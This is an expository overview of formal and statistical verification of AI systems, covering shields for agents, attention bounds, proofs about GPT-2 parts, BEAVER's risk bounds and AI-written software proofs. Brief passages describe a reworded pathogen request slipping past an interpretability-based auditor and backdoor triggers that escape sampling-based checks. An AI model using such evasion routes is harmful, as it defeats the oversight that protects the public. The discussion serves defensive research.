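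The shield calculation doesn't use the agent's network, so the set of safe actions would be the same whether the policy had 13,000 parameters or 3 trillion. The guarantee also still holds after further training, as long as every action passes through the shield.

The size of the model still matters. With battery levels and distances from 0 to 100, the robot's shield has to cover about 10,000 states. If the robot must also avoid five people who can each stand in any of 100 places, the number of states grows by a factor of 100⁵, to about 100 trillion. Designers can make the model much smaller by including only what affects safety. For example, they can leave out which packages the robot is carrying when they build the battery shield. But as the environment becomes more open, it is harder to decide what can safely be left out.

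Shields can also be small programs. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the best neural network verifiers of the time could not handle a neural controller with complex dynamics over an unlimited time. The researchers therefore produced a much simpler program that approximates the neural policy, verified that the program is safe, and ran it alongside the network as a shield. The program does not need to perform as well as the network, because the network still provides the performance. Ammann wants a similar arrangement for power grids, with a main controller and a backup.

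Researchers have not yet shown that shields can protect an agent in a complicated open environment. According to Marzari and colleagues, shielding has so far been demonstrated mainly in small environments with finitely many states. Delgrange similarly argues that probabilistic shields and learned certificates need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, need fully known dynamics, or do not scale to large domains.

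### Recent attempts to reach larger environments

One way forward is to compute shields faster. Computing a shield for a random environment requires finding the highest achievable probability of staying safe from each state. Model checkers already solve problems of this kind when they search for the best policy. *Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement* (Evangelidis, Vázquez and Gerasimou, 2026) divides a large model into blocks, solves each block using the current values at its borders, and repeats until the values settle. The method subdivides only the blocks in which the values vary a lot. In a warehouse, this means more computation for the crowded aisles between shelves than for open floor.

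On models with up to a million states, their method was up to twice as fast as the standard model checker PRISM. That helps engineers, who may have to verify the entire model again after moving a single shelf. But if each new variable multiplies the number of states by ten, doubling the speed isn't enough to handle even one more variable in the same time. The method also keeps every state separate, so it does not make the model smaller. Evangelidis and colleagues note that PRISM and Storm still run out of time on large problems in recent benchmarks.

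Other researchers accept a weaker guarantee than a worst-case proof. The survey by Marzari and colleagues describes a 2025 method that monitors an agent while it runs and uses a barrier function to keep it away from unsafe states. The method provides high confidence that the agent will stay safe over long periods. This may be a sensible compromise for many robots, provided that people don't describe the result as a proof.

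Delgrange would also like agents to produce new models when their surroundings change. If the delivery robot finds its corridor blocked, a language model would use the robot's observations to write a new world model in PRISM's language. A model checker would test the world model against the specification and report any counterexamples, which the language model would use to revise it. The robot could then plan a new route with the revised model. This is still a proposal, and Delgrange acknowledges that the generated programs may be inconsistent. It could save people much of the work of writing models, and that work is one of the main reasons shields are rare outside small test environments. But the new model may still leave out the forklifts, and the model checker would not detect the omission.

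## What can be proved about large language models

Delgrange's proposal does not require verifying the language model itself, which would mean overcoming three obstacles. First, language models are transformers, whose central operation, attention, is harder to bound than a ReLU. Second, their inputs are discrete and far too numerous to enumerate. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts. Third, many of the properties people care about most, such as honesty, have no agreed formal statement, a problem that better bounds on attention would not solve.

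### Why attention is hard to bound

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates these lists layer by layer. An attention head computes three more lists from each token's list, called a query, a key and a value. It scores a pair of tokens by multiplying one token's query by the other's key, number by number, and adding up the products. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

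A ReLU has one varying input and two straight pieces, but a score multiplies two quantities that may both vary. Suppose q and k each lie between −1 and 1. Their product does too, but linear bound propagation needs a flat plane that lies above the product everywhere. There are two natural choices:

qk ≤ q − k + 1 and qk ≤ k − q + 1.

Each plane is exact along two edges of the square of possible inputs but reaches 3 at one corner, where the true product is −1. The average of the two planes is 1 everywhere, the product's true maximum. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) points out that the leading earlier method always used the same plane. In the paper's method, an optimiser chooses how to mix the two planes for each product, much as α-CROWN chooses a slope for each ReLU.

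Researchers disagree about which part of attention makes it hard to verify. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) attributes the difficulty to the softmax, but also shows that once a verifier has a separate range for each score, it can quickly find the exact worst case of the weighted average. Suppose two tokens have values 0 and 10, and each score can be anything from 0 to 1. The output is highest when the second token's score is 1 and the first's is 0, which gives about 7.3. With n tokens, the verifier sorts them by value, then sets the scores of tokens above a cut-off to their maximum and the rest to their minimum. It has to try only n + 1 cut-offs instead of all 2ⁿ combinations of maximum and minimum scores.

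Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, attributes the difficulty to the products. He proves that finding the worst case is NP-hard for a single attention head with two tokens when both tokens' lists can vary within boxes. If the score can vary by a moderate amount, no fast method can always estimate the worst case to within 0.5% of the output's range unless P = NP.

However, the problem becomes easy if each word can be replaced only by words from a list. A sentence of 20 words with ten options each has 10²⁰ versions, but Ataei's method finds the exact worst case for one attention head from about 2,000 scores. For each choice of the query word, the other words contribute separately, so the method never has to check their combinations. Discrete inputs are therefore not an obstacle in themselves, but the shortcut stops working after the first layer, because the numbers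 at each position then depend on many words at once.

### Proofs about whole transformers

The vision-transformer benchmark in VNN-COMP roughly indicates what general-purpose verifiers can do. Kaulen and colleagues describe two networks, one with two layers and one with three, each with three attention heads per layer and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The networks cut each CIFAR-10 picture into 4 or 16 patches, which serve as tokens, and classify the pictures with about 60% accuracy. The benchmark's creators deliberately made the networks shallow and narrow, and replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify.

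The specification allows each colour value to change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Even so, Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 instances in the 2026 competition. The benchmark's creators had removed pictures that a simple method could verify, so the verifier would do better on unfiltered pictures. Size doesn't explain why these transformers are hard to verify, because VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, has about 1,800 times as many parameters.

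Exact softmax bounds help, but mostly on easy tasks. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested small attention models that read handwritten digits, allowing changes of up to 0.03 to each pixel value. When a model only had to tell 0 from 1, the exact bounds let them certify 78% of correctly classified images, up from 20%. With all ten digits, the share rose from 0.1% to 1.2%.

Liu and colleagues verified considerably larger models that judge whether a review is positive or negative. Their deepest model has six layers, and they also tested TinyBERT, a compact language model with four. Based on its layer sizes, the six-layer model has roughly nine million parameters, excluding its table of word representations. It is one of the largest complete transformers verified recently, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 300,000 times as many parameters.

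The specification is also narrow. It requires the classification of one review to stay the same when the numbers representing a single word change slightly. On the six-layer models, the optimised planes certified changes up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method could. But most points in the region around a word's representation correspond to no word, and a small region may not contain a single synonym. These models also give only one classification per review. A chatbot adds each token it produces to its input and runs again, so a proof about a whole answer would have to cover hundreds of these steps.

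VNN-COMP's safeNLP benchmark consists of small sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 2025. Each classifier has 4,000 parameters and receives 30 numbers that a separate language model has computed from the sentence. The proofs cover the classifier but not the language model, so they don't limit how far rephrasing a sentence might move those 30 numbers.

### Proofs about parts of GPT-2

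Researchers have proved properties of individual parts of larger models. Ataei tested his method on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. When he held the query fixed, his bounds were typically four to twenty times tighter than those from CROWN and α-CROWN. But each proof covers only one head, for an assumed range of inputs.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verified a different kind of component of a language model. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which algorithm a trained network has learned. Individual units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a more readable stand-in for part of the model, whose units are labeled, for example by topic. A safety auditor could then block a request when units about growing a pathogen become active. In one example,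 a slightly reworded request activated units about workplace culture instead, and the auditor would have let it through.

Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to prove limits on how far the stand-in's output can differ from the real layer's when synonyms replace words. They obtained limits for every layer of GPT-2, but the gap grew so much in later layers that they doubt the labels still mean much there. Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind reduced the proven limit by about 90%. Even then, they could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of its 20 most active units. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has a similar aim for attention. It extends findings about a single input, such as which tokens receive the most weight, to a region around that input.

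These proofs are valid, but together they do not verify GPT-2 as a whole. Ladner and Althoff write that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model, so they estimated each layer's possible inputs from examples instead of computing them from the previous layers. A sentence outside the examples could therefore give a layer inputs that the proof does not cover.

Sometimes the specification would also be false. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word in each sentence with a synonym, GPT-2's prediction of the next token changed for 21% of the sentences, so no verifier could prove that the prediction stays the same for those.

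### Is verification possible even in theory?

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) proved in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that no program can always determine whether any input, however long, makes a transformer give a forbidden output. Their proof applies to the idealised transformers that theorists usually study. If the transformer stores numbers with a fixed number of digits, as real computers do, the problem becomes decidable in some settings, but solving it can still take exponentially long.

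*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) determines exactly how hard the problem is for a simplified type of attention that picks only the position with the highest score. The problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that in the worst case the memory required grows exponentially with the transformer's size. It is this hard because a small transformer can check whether its input counts correctly to an enormous number. For any n, there is a transformer whose size grows only moderately with n but whose shortest accepted input has at least 2^(2ⁿ) tokens. For n = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ tokens.

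A failure that needs such a long input would never matter in practice. Real models accept a limited number of tokens, so the set of prompts is finite, though far too large to check one by one. The theorems therefore rule out a method that works for every transformer and every input length, but little follows from them about a particular trained model. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot count so high, because these may be easier to verify.

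### How understanding a network shortens the proof

A verifier normally treats a network as a collection of numbers. If people know which algorithm the network has learned, they may be able to cover many inputs with one argument. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on 151 very small transformers. Each has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. Given four whole numbers from 0 to 63, it correctly outputs the largest about 99.9% of the time.

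The theorem to be proved is a lower bound on accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The simplest proof runs the network on every input. This gives the exact accuracy, but each number added to the input multiplies the work by more than 64.

Gross and colleagues examined the weights and found that the networks use a simple method. The attention head gives larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number that receives the most to the output. For the input 5, 9, 10, 12, the number 12 receives about 90% of the attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

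This makes a shorter proof possible. The head outputs a weighted average, so the result for a mixed input lies between the results for simpler inputs. The simpler inputs contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network is right on all the simpler inputs that can be made from a mixed input, it must also be right on the mixed input. This reduces the number of cases from the order of 64⁴ to the order of 64³. For inputs of 20 numbers, checking every case would take about 10³⁶ runs, while the work for the shorter proof would grow only with the square of the input's length.

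Still shorter proofs use more of the explanation. For example, they treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst case for that group, or they replace a table of attention scores with a simple formula and a limit on its error. The results table shows averages, with proof length measured by the amount of computation, because anyone checking a proof has to repeat its computation.

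| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers and approximate | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first shortcut is well worth using, since it cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the accuracy that can be proved by less than five percentage points. The next cuts the work by another factor of 16 but lowers provable accuracy by 25 points. The networks are as accurate as before, but the proof has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

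The last two rows show that the tightness of the limit depends on more than the proof's length. The cruder proof takes the worst case of two terms separately, even though both depend on the same number. In the same way, if x lies between 0 and 1, treating the two x's in x − x separately gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Gross and colleagues also compared proofs of the same type across networks, and found that the limit was tighter for networks whose attention scores fitted the simple formula more closely. A proof can therefore be used to test an explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this use.

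The first networks studied this way had only attention layers, but language models also contain ReLU layers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the method to a ReLU layer in a small network that does clock arithmetic (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). Researchers had already explained most of how such networks work but had treated the ReLU layer as a black box. The paper explains how that layer works and supports the explanation with a formal proof. These are still toy tasks, chosen because a person can state the right answer exactly.

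### Whether a large network has a short proof at all

Gross and colleagues identify an obstacle that may become much worse in large networks. Each simplification leaves a small error that looks like random noise. When they simplified several of the network's tables separately, the errors mostly cancelled out, but the proof had to allow for them all adding up. The resulting bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude too large, so the proof no longer showed anything useful.

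Suppose a network's output contains 1,000 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the errors typically add up to about 0.3 in size, but a proof that uses only the size of each error has to allow for a total of 10. Working out every sign would give a tighter bound, but the proof would then be as long as the computation it was supposed to replace. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short explanation of why such errors do not build up across layers. If so, a large network might behave well even though no proof of manageable length could show it.

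This remains a conjecture. One reply is that developers can influence the amount of noise. Ladner and Althoff's retrained stand-in suggests that training can make a component much easier to describe accurately. But the stand-in is an aid for interpreting the model, and nobody has shown that a frontier model itself could be trained this way without losing ability. Using a gatekeeper avoids the problem for outputs that another program can check.

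The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded the work by Gross and colleagues, proposes to drop the requirement of proof. Its researchers Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked in 2022 whether one could formalise "heuristic arguments", which support an estimate without proving it. The basic rule, called a presumption of independence, is to treat two quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. In the example above, the rule gives a total error of about 0.3, because nothing suggests that the signs are linked.

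Mathematicians often reason like this about unsolved problems. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) cites Terence Tao, who uses the same presumption to explain why a famous conjecture in number theory is probably true. Suppose a neural network can cause a disaster only if two internal warning signals fail, and each fails on one input in 1,000. The first estimate is one in a million. Learning that the same unusual phrase disables both signals might raise the estimate to almost one in 1,000.

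The example also shows the weakness of the approach, which is that a new argument can overturn a heuristic estimate but not a correct proof. Assuming independence is especially risky if somebody has planted a backdoor, because the estimate would miss the link between the trigger and the harmful output unless one of the arguments described it. The 2024 paper did not settle what conditions a good estimator should meet, so the idea was at that point a research programme that could not yet be used to assess a language model. Gross and colleagues nevertheless suggest typical-case guarantees of this kind as one way around the noise problem.

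### Statistical certificates

Sampling can also be used to estimate how often a large model responds acceptably. *Lumos* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers choose a distribution of prompts, draw some at random, count the acceptable responses and calculate a confidence interval for the true rate. If 299 prompts all produce acceptable responses, one can be 95% confident that the rate for that distribution is at least 99%. The calculation is the same for a model of any size.

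The result is often called a certificate, but it differs from a formal guarantee. An unlucky sample could make it wrong, and it allows some failures. More importantly, it applies only to the chosen distribution. Someone trying to misuse the model will look for prompts that make it fail, however rare they are in the sample.

For a single prompt, a program can replace part of the sampling with proof. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to calculate guaranteed limits on how likely the model is to give an acceptable response. The program builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one. When a response is complete, another program, called an oracle, checks whether it is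 acceptable.

Suppose the program has finished acceptable responses with a total probability of 60% and unacceptable ones with a total of 15%. The remaining 25% belongs to unfinished responses, so the probability of an acceptable response is between 60% and 85%. If the requirement is 90%, the prompt has already failed and the program can stop. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that exploring responses in any other order would not reduce the number of model runs needed to resolve all those above a given probability.

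BEAVER checked five models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters for privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic language. With the same budget, it identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling-based method. A further experiment combined BEAVER with random sampling by wrapping the same request in adversarial instructions drawn from a distribution. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the instructions in that distribution were risky for every model and task.

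These models have roughly 400 to 8,000 times as many parameters as the six-layer transformer that Liu and colleagues verified as a whole. BEAVER can handle models this large because it only runs them, as Bak and Tran did with the collision-avoidance networks, and considers one prompt at a time. The oracle also replaces the missing specification. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal definition, so the limits hold only for the property the oracle checks, which may be defined by a list of forbidden strings or by the output of another neural network.

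Certifying a prompt as safe is much harder, because the program then has to account for nearly all the probability. If every token of a 200-token answer has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of less than one in a billion, and the rest is spread over a vast number of alternatives. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) address the easier task of proving lower limits on the probability of harm. They use the model's internal activity to steer the search towards harmful responses, which lets them prove a limit even when the probability is extremely small. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that a lower limit can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe.

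That is still useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model, since a proven failure rate is enough to reject it. But the strongest reason for wanting proofs was the possibility of deliberate failure, and these methods hardly address it. If a backdoor responds only to one string of ten tokens, a random prompt will almost certainly not contain it. BEAVER would correctly calculate the risk for each prompt it received, and the backdoor would not affect any of the results.

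## Whether AI-written proofs remove the cost of verification

For most of its history, formal verification was too expensive for all but a few small, critical programs. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI expected AI to lower the cost by writing the proofs, and it largely has in mathematics and ordinary software. It is much less clear that AI also lowers the cost of proofs about neural networks.

### What a proof used to cost

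The usual example of the work verification takes is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. Its developers proved that the code does what its specification requires. According to the research group Trustworthy Systems, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the proof covered 7,500 lines of the C. People wrote the proof by hand in the proof assistant Isabelle, and it took 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each verified line of C. The project took about 25 person-years, or one person-year for every 300 verified lines. About 12 of those years went into verifying the kernel itself and most of the rest into tools and proof libraries.

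CompCert, a C compiler proved to preserve the meaning of the programs it translates, took less work. Xavier Leroy, who led the project, reported in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009) that it had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq. The compiler's algorithms made up 14% of those lines and the correctness proof 76%.

The proofs did make the software better. The seL4 project's website quotes researchers who tested C compilers on random programs. They found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, but not bugs of this kind in CompCert. They used about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and its 2011 development version was the only compiler they could not get to generate wrong code.

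DARPA, an American defence research agency, tested verified software on a larger system in its HACMS programme. Engineers rebuilt parts of the software of Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter, with seL4 and other verified components. *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (Kevin Hartnett, 2016) reports that professional attackers then had six weeks with the aircraft and more access to its network than a real attacker could expect. Even when they started from inside one part of the system, such as the camera software, they could not reach the flight controls. This is good evidence that verified software can keep programs isolated from each other, but not that the helicopter would fly well, which the engineers had not proved.

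A 2016 post on the blog microkerneldude, *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff*, argued that seL4 had cost much less than traditional high-assurance software, for which one vendor had quoted about $1,000 a line. It was still two to three times as expensive as software without such assurance. The post attributed the extra cost to labour, because people had written almost all of the proof by hand, and it had by then grown to a quarter of a million lines.

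### How quickly AI learned to prove theorems

In 2024, Omohundro wrote in reply to Dickson that several experts expected AI to reach human PhD level at theorem proving by 2026. He believed this would "open the floodgates" to applications, including safety. The theorem-proving forecast was correct and, if anything, too cautious. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model, although people substantially improved on the result within weeks.

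Progress then sped up. A few days later, according to *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof Nexus system had settled nine more of Erdős's problems and written the proofs in Lean. In August, an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten major open problems. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted in TheZvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, said the company had tried others without success and had not yet solved a Millennium Prize problem. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, followed later in the year.

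On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers. Its models spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how well algorithms can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI also released a Lean version. The Record reported in December that Anthropic's November papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, also came with proofs checked in Lean.

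The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem gives the clearest measure of what a large proof now costs. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages that took months to check. In 2024, mathematicians began a multi-year project to translate a proof into Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents then completed a translation in 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. The finished proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and the agents produced about six billion tokens of output. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, that output would cost about $60,000.

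At this pace, the agents wrote as many lines as the original seL4 proof about every four hours. The comparison is crude because lines in different proof assistants aren't equivalent, and about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof came from earlier failed attempts. Even so, a modest computing bill now covers work that used to take specialists years.

### Verified software written by AI

*Vericoding* means having a model write a program and its proof from a formal specification. For *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 specifications and tested ordinary language models on them. Tegmark's figures of 82% for Dafny and 27% for Lean come from this benchmark. The models also solved 44% of the tasks in Verus, a verification tool for Rust. On an older and easier kind of Dafny task, where the model only has to get existing code through the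 verifier, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Dafny's automatic solver probably explains part of the gap between Dafny and Lean, because it fills in small steps that a Lean proof must spell out.

In all these tasks, someone else had already written the specification. Scores are far lower when the system has to do the whole job, including the specification. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, report end-to-end scores for VeriContest, a set of programming-contest problems in Rust. Their system, built on Claude Opus 4.7, scored 7.8%, while the previous best published score was 5.5%, for GPT-5.5. Newer models would probably do better. Researchers have also moved to more realistic tests, such as Dalek Bench, which *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses. In it, the model has to complete or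 repair Lean proofs inside an existing code base.

Practitioners report the same fall in labour. In an early trial, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert to act as "project manager". In July 2025, the company Category spent four person-weeks proving that every transaction its blockchain accepts can pay its fees. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* says the company would not be surprised if agents could now do over 95% of that proof.

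The largest project so far came in October 2026, when Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to verify compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the project as evidence that verification no longer needs years of expert effort. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to look for crashes. The team automatically converted each test into a theorem about every possible input, and Claude then proved it in Rocq. The theorems cover 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, provided the processor and operating system behave as the model describes.

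The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and it prepared fixes. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

Google DeepMind's verification of Signal's messaging code covers much less software but proves deeper properties, such as forward secrecy. The work took four weeks, and people had to review only about 1% of the code base, according to *AlphaProof Code: KI beweist Signal-Verschlüsselung* (Schock, 2026), an article on the German website SmartHome Kompass. Google DeepMind also put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and both times the system produced a checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This helps check the specification, because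 one that was too weak might have allowed the bugs.

AI-written proofs have made software verification much more common, as Omohundro predicted. The safety applications he had in mind are only beginning to appear, mainly as more secure infrastructure.

### Specifications that demand too little

The Anthropic project could grow so large partly because nobody had to decide what each library should do. Not crashing is a sensible requirement for almost any program, and the existing tests already showed which functions to check. But a library that never crashes can still return wrong answers, and proving that it returns the right ones requires a separate specification. The team did this for the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression code, where a published standard already described the correct behaviour.

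Most programs have no such standard. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. A proof assistant can't decide whether items must come out in the order they went in, whether the computer can run out of memory, or which operations can be interrupted halfway. Someone has to make these decisions before anyone can prove the queue correct.

A verifier's approval may mean very little if the specification is missing or weak. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes programs in Dafny before translating them into Python. On a standard set of programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, which states what the output should be, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in the separate specification. For the rest, Dafny had mostly proved basic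 properties, such as that the program would finish. The example in the model's prompt had no postcondition either, so the omission was not cheating. The 94.7% figure is more informative than the 1.9% because, as Vempaty and colleagues stress, a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate definition.

Their own system requires a postcondition that refers to the specification. This helps, but a program can still be wrong if the specification is too weak. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification, MaxCorrect, only requires the result to be zero or more. A program that always returns 0 satisfies it, even for the list 5, 3, 7. In their two Rust benchmarks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the programs that passed every formal check still failed hidden tests.

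AI also makes mistakes when it translates informal statements into formal ones, and some of these mistakes are harder to detect than others. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a harmless example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). An obvious way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean produces a false statement, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Any attempt to prove this statement will fail, so somebody will notice the mistake.

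A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove causes no such failure. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from the FaithformBench benchmark, which gave AI translators a deliberately wrong step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). One translator declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. The benchmark's creators found this kind of silent correction in every specially trained translator they tested, and it was worst in those that translated correct statements best.

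Other mistakes in a specification make the proof cover fewer cases. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark of verifiable code generation, includes a task where the input k can be as large as the number of distinct items in a list. An AI-written specification required k to be strictly smaller than that number. A program could be proven correct under this specification and still fail when k equals the number of distinct items.

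These errors are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Using another AI as a reviewer helps only partly, since AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in a study of Verus specifications. Models of existing software have the same problem. When a research team asked Claude to describe how the database etcd keeps its copies consistent, it returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm. The description passed every check but had little to do with etcd's actual code.

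Even expert reviewers can have a lot to read. Buzzard notes that around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code come with files that do not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never claimed they did. He also describes a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. Checking the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem was easy because Lean's main library already contained a trusted version, and a program could confirm that the two matched.

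A machine-checked proof can also establish the right theorem by a different argument from the one people read. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. Such a mismatch matters little to someone who needs only the theorem, but it could mislead an engineer who reads an AI's explanation of why a controller is safe and assumes that the checker has confirmed that explanation.

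Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that when a proof took years of work, outsiders could assume that the theorem was worth proving, because the team had its reputation at stake and its work went through extensive peer review. Now anyone can produce a checked proof of something trivial, and the amount of supposedly verified software has grown far faster than the number of people able to review it.

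### Upkeep and faulty checkers

Software changes, and a proof covers only the version it describes. Proofs about compiled code are especially likely to stop applying, because even a different compiler setting can change the instructions. Proof assistants change too. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that new versions of Lean used to break earlier definitions and theorems, so people constantly had to update the libraries. AI should make this maintenance much easier, since current agents are good at tasks like repairing broken proofs. But if the program's intended behaviour changes, someone has to review the specification again.

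Bugs in the proof checker are more worrying, because a false proof could pass unnoticed. AI agents have become very good at finding such bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) links to two August 2026 reports on flaws in Lean's kernel and describes how Lean's developers responded. Lean now includes four additional kernels, and users can check a proof with all of them. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, and proved it consistent under heavy expert supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, but not in the compiler or the other software it runs on. A second version is written in another language, Rust, so the same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both.

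Software that a proof leaves unverified can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes) reports that testing a verified version of zlib with generated inputs exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the unverified code that every Lean program relies on.

Proof checkers must also be able to handle very long proofs. When Buzzard tried to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. De Moura writes that one Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines and that people are proposing libraries of over a billion. He says the current way of rechecking proofs with separate kernels does not scale that far. His team is working on more compact formats and on checking only what has changed.

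### Finding a proof and shortening it

AI has made proofs easier to find, but there is little sign that it makes them shorter. In the Anthropic project, a typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. The seL4 proof needed 27 lines for each line of C, and a line of C usually compiles to several instructions. It also established much more than the absence of crashes. The two figures are not directly comparable, because proofs about machine code spell out details that proofs about C can skip. Still, the Anthropic project needed 180 million lines of proof, and it became practical because Claude could write that many.

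This is usually tolerable in software. A loop may run a billion times, but a proof can cover every pass with one argument that a property stays true from each pass to the next. The programmer normally had a reason to expect the loop to work, and the proof makes that reason explicit. Mathematicians also tend to work on conjectures they have some reason to believe. A trained network doesn't come with reasons like these, because nobody designed its weights.

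Skill at proving theorems can still make some proofs about networks much shorter. In the toy network that adds 30 copies of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), an AI that notices each copy cancels to zero could replace a billion cases with about 30 short steps. Gross and colleagues similarly shortened proofs about tiny transformers by understanding how the transformers worked.

If there is no such pattern to find, faster search helps very little. If a property depends on 40 ReLUs, and every combination of active and inactive ReLUs has to be settled separately, there are about 1.1 trillion cases. At one line per case, agents writing at the pace of the Fermat project would need about 2,500 years. Agents a thousand times faster could handle only ten more ReLUs in the same time. A sensible agent would instead write a small checking program, prove it correct once, and run it on every case. This would be vastly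 faster, but each additional ReLU would still double the running time. The obstacle is then the length of the proof, and some researchers suspect that large networks often have no short one.

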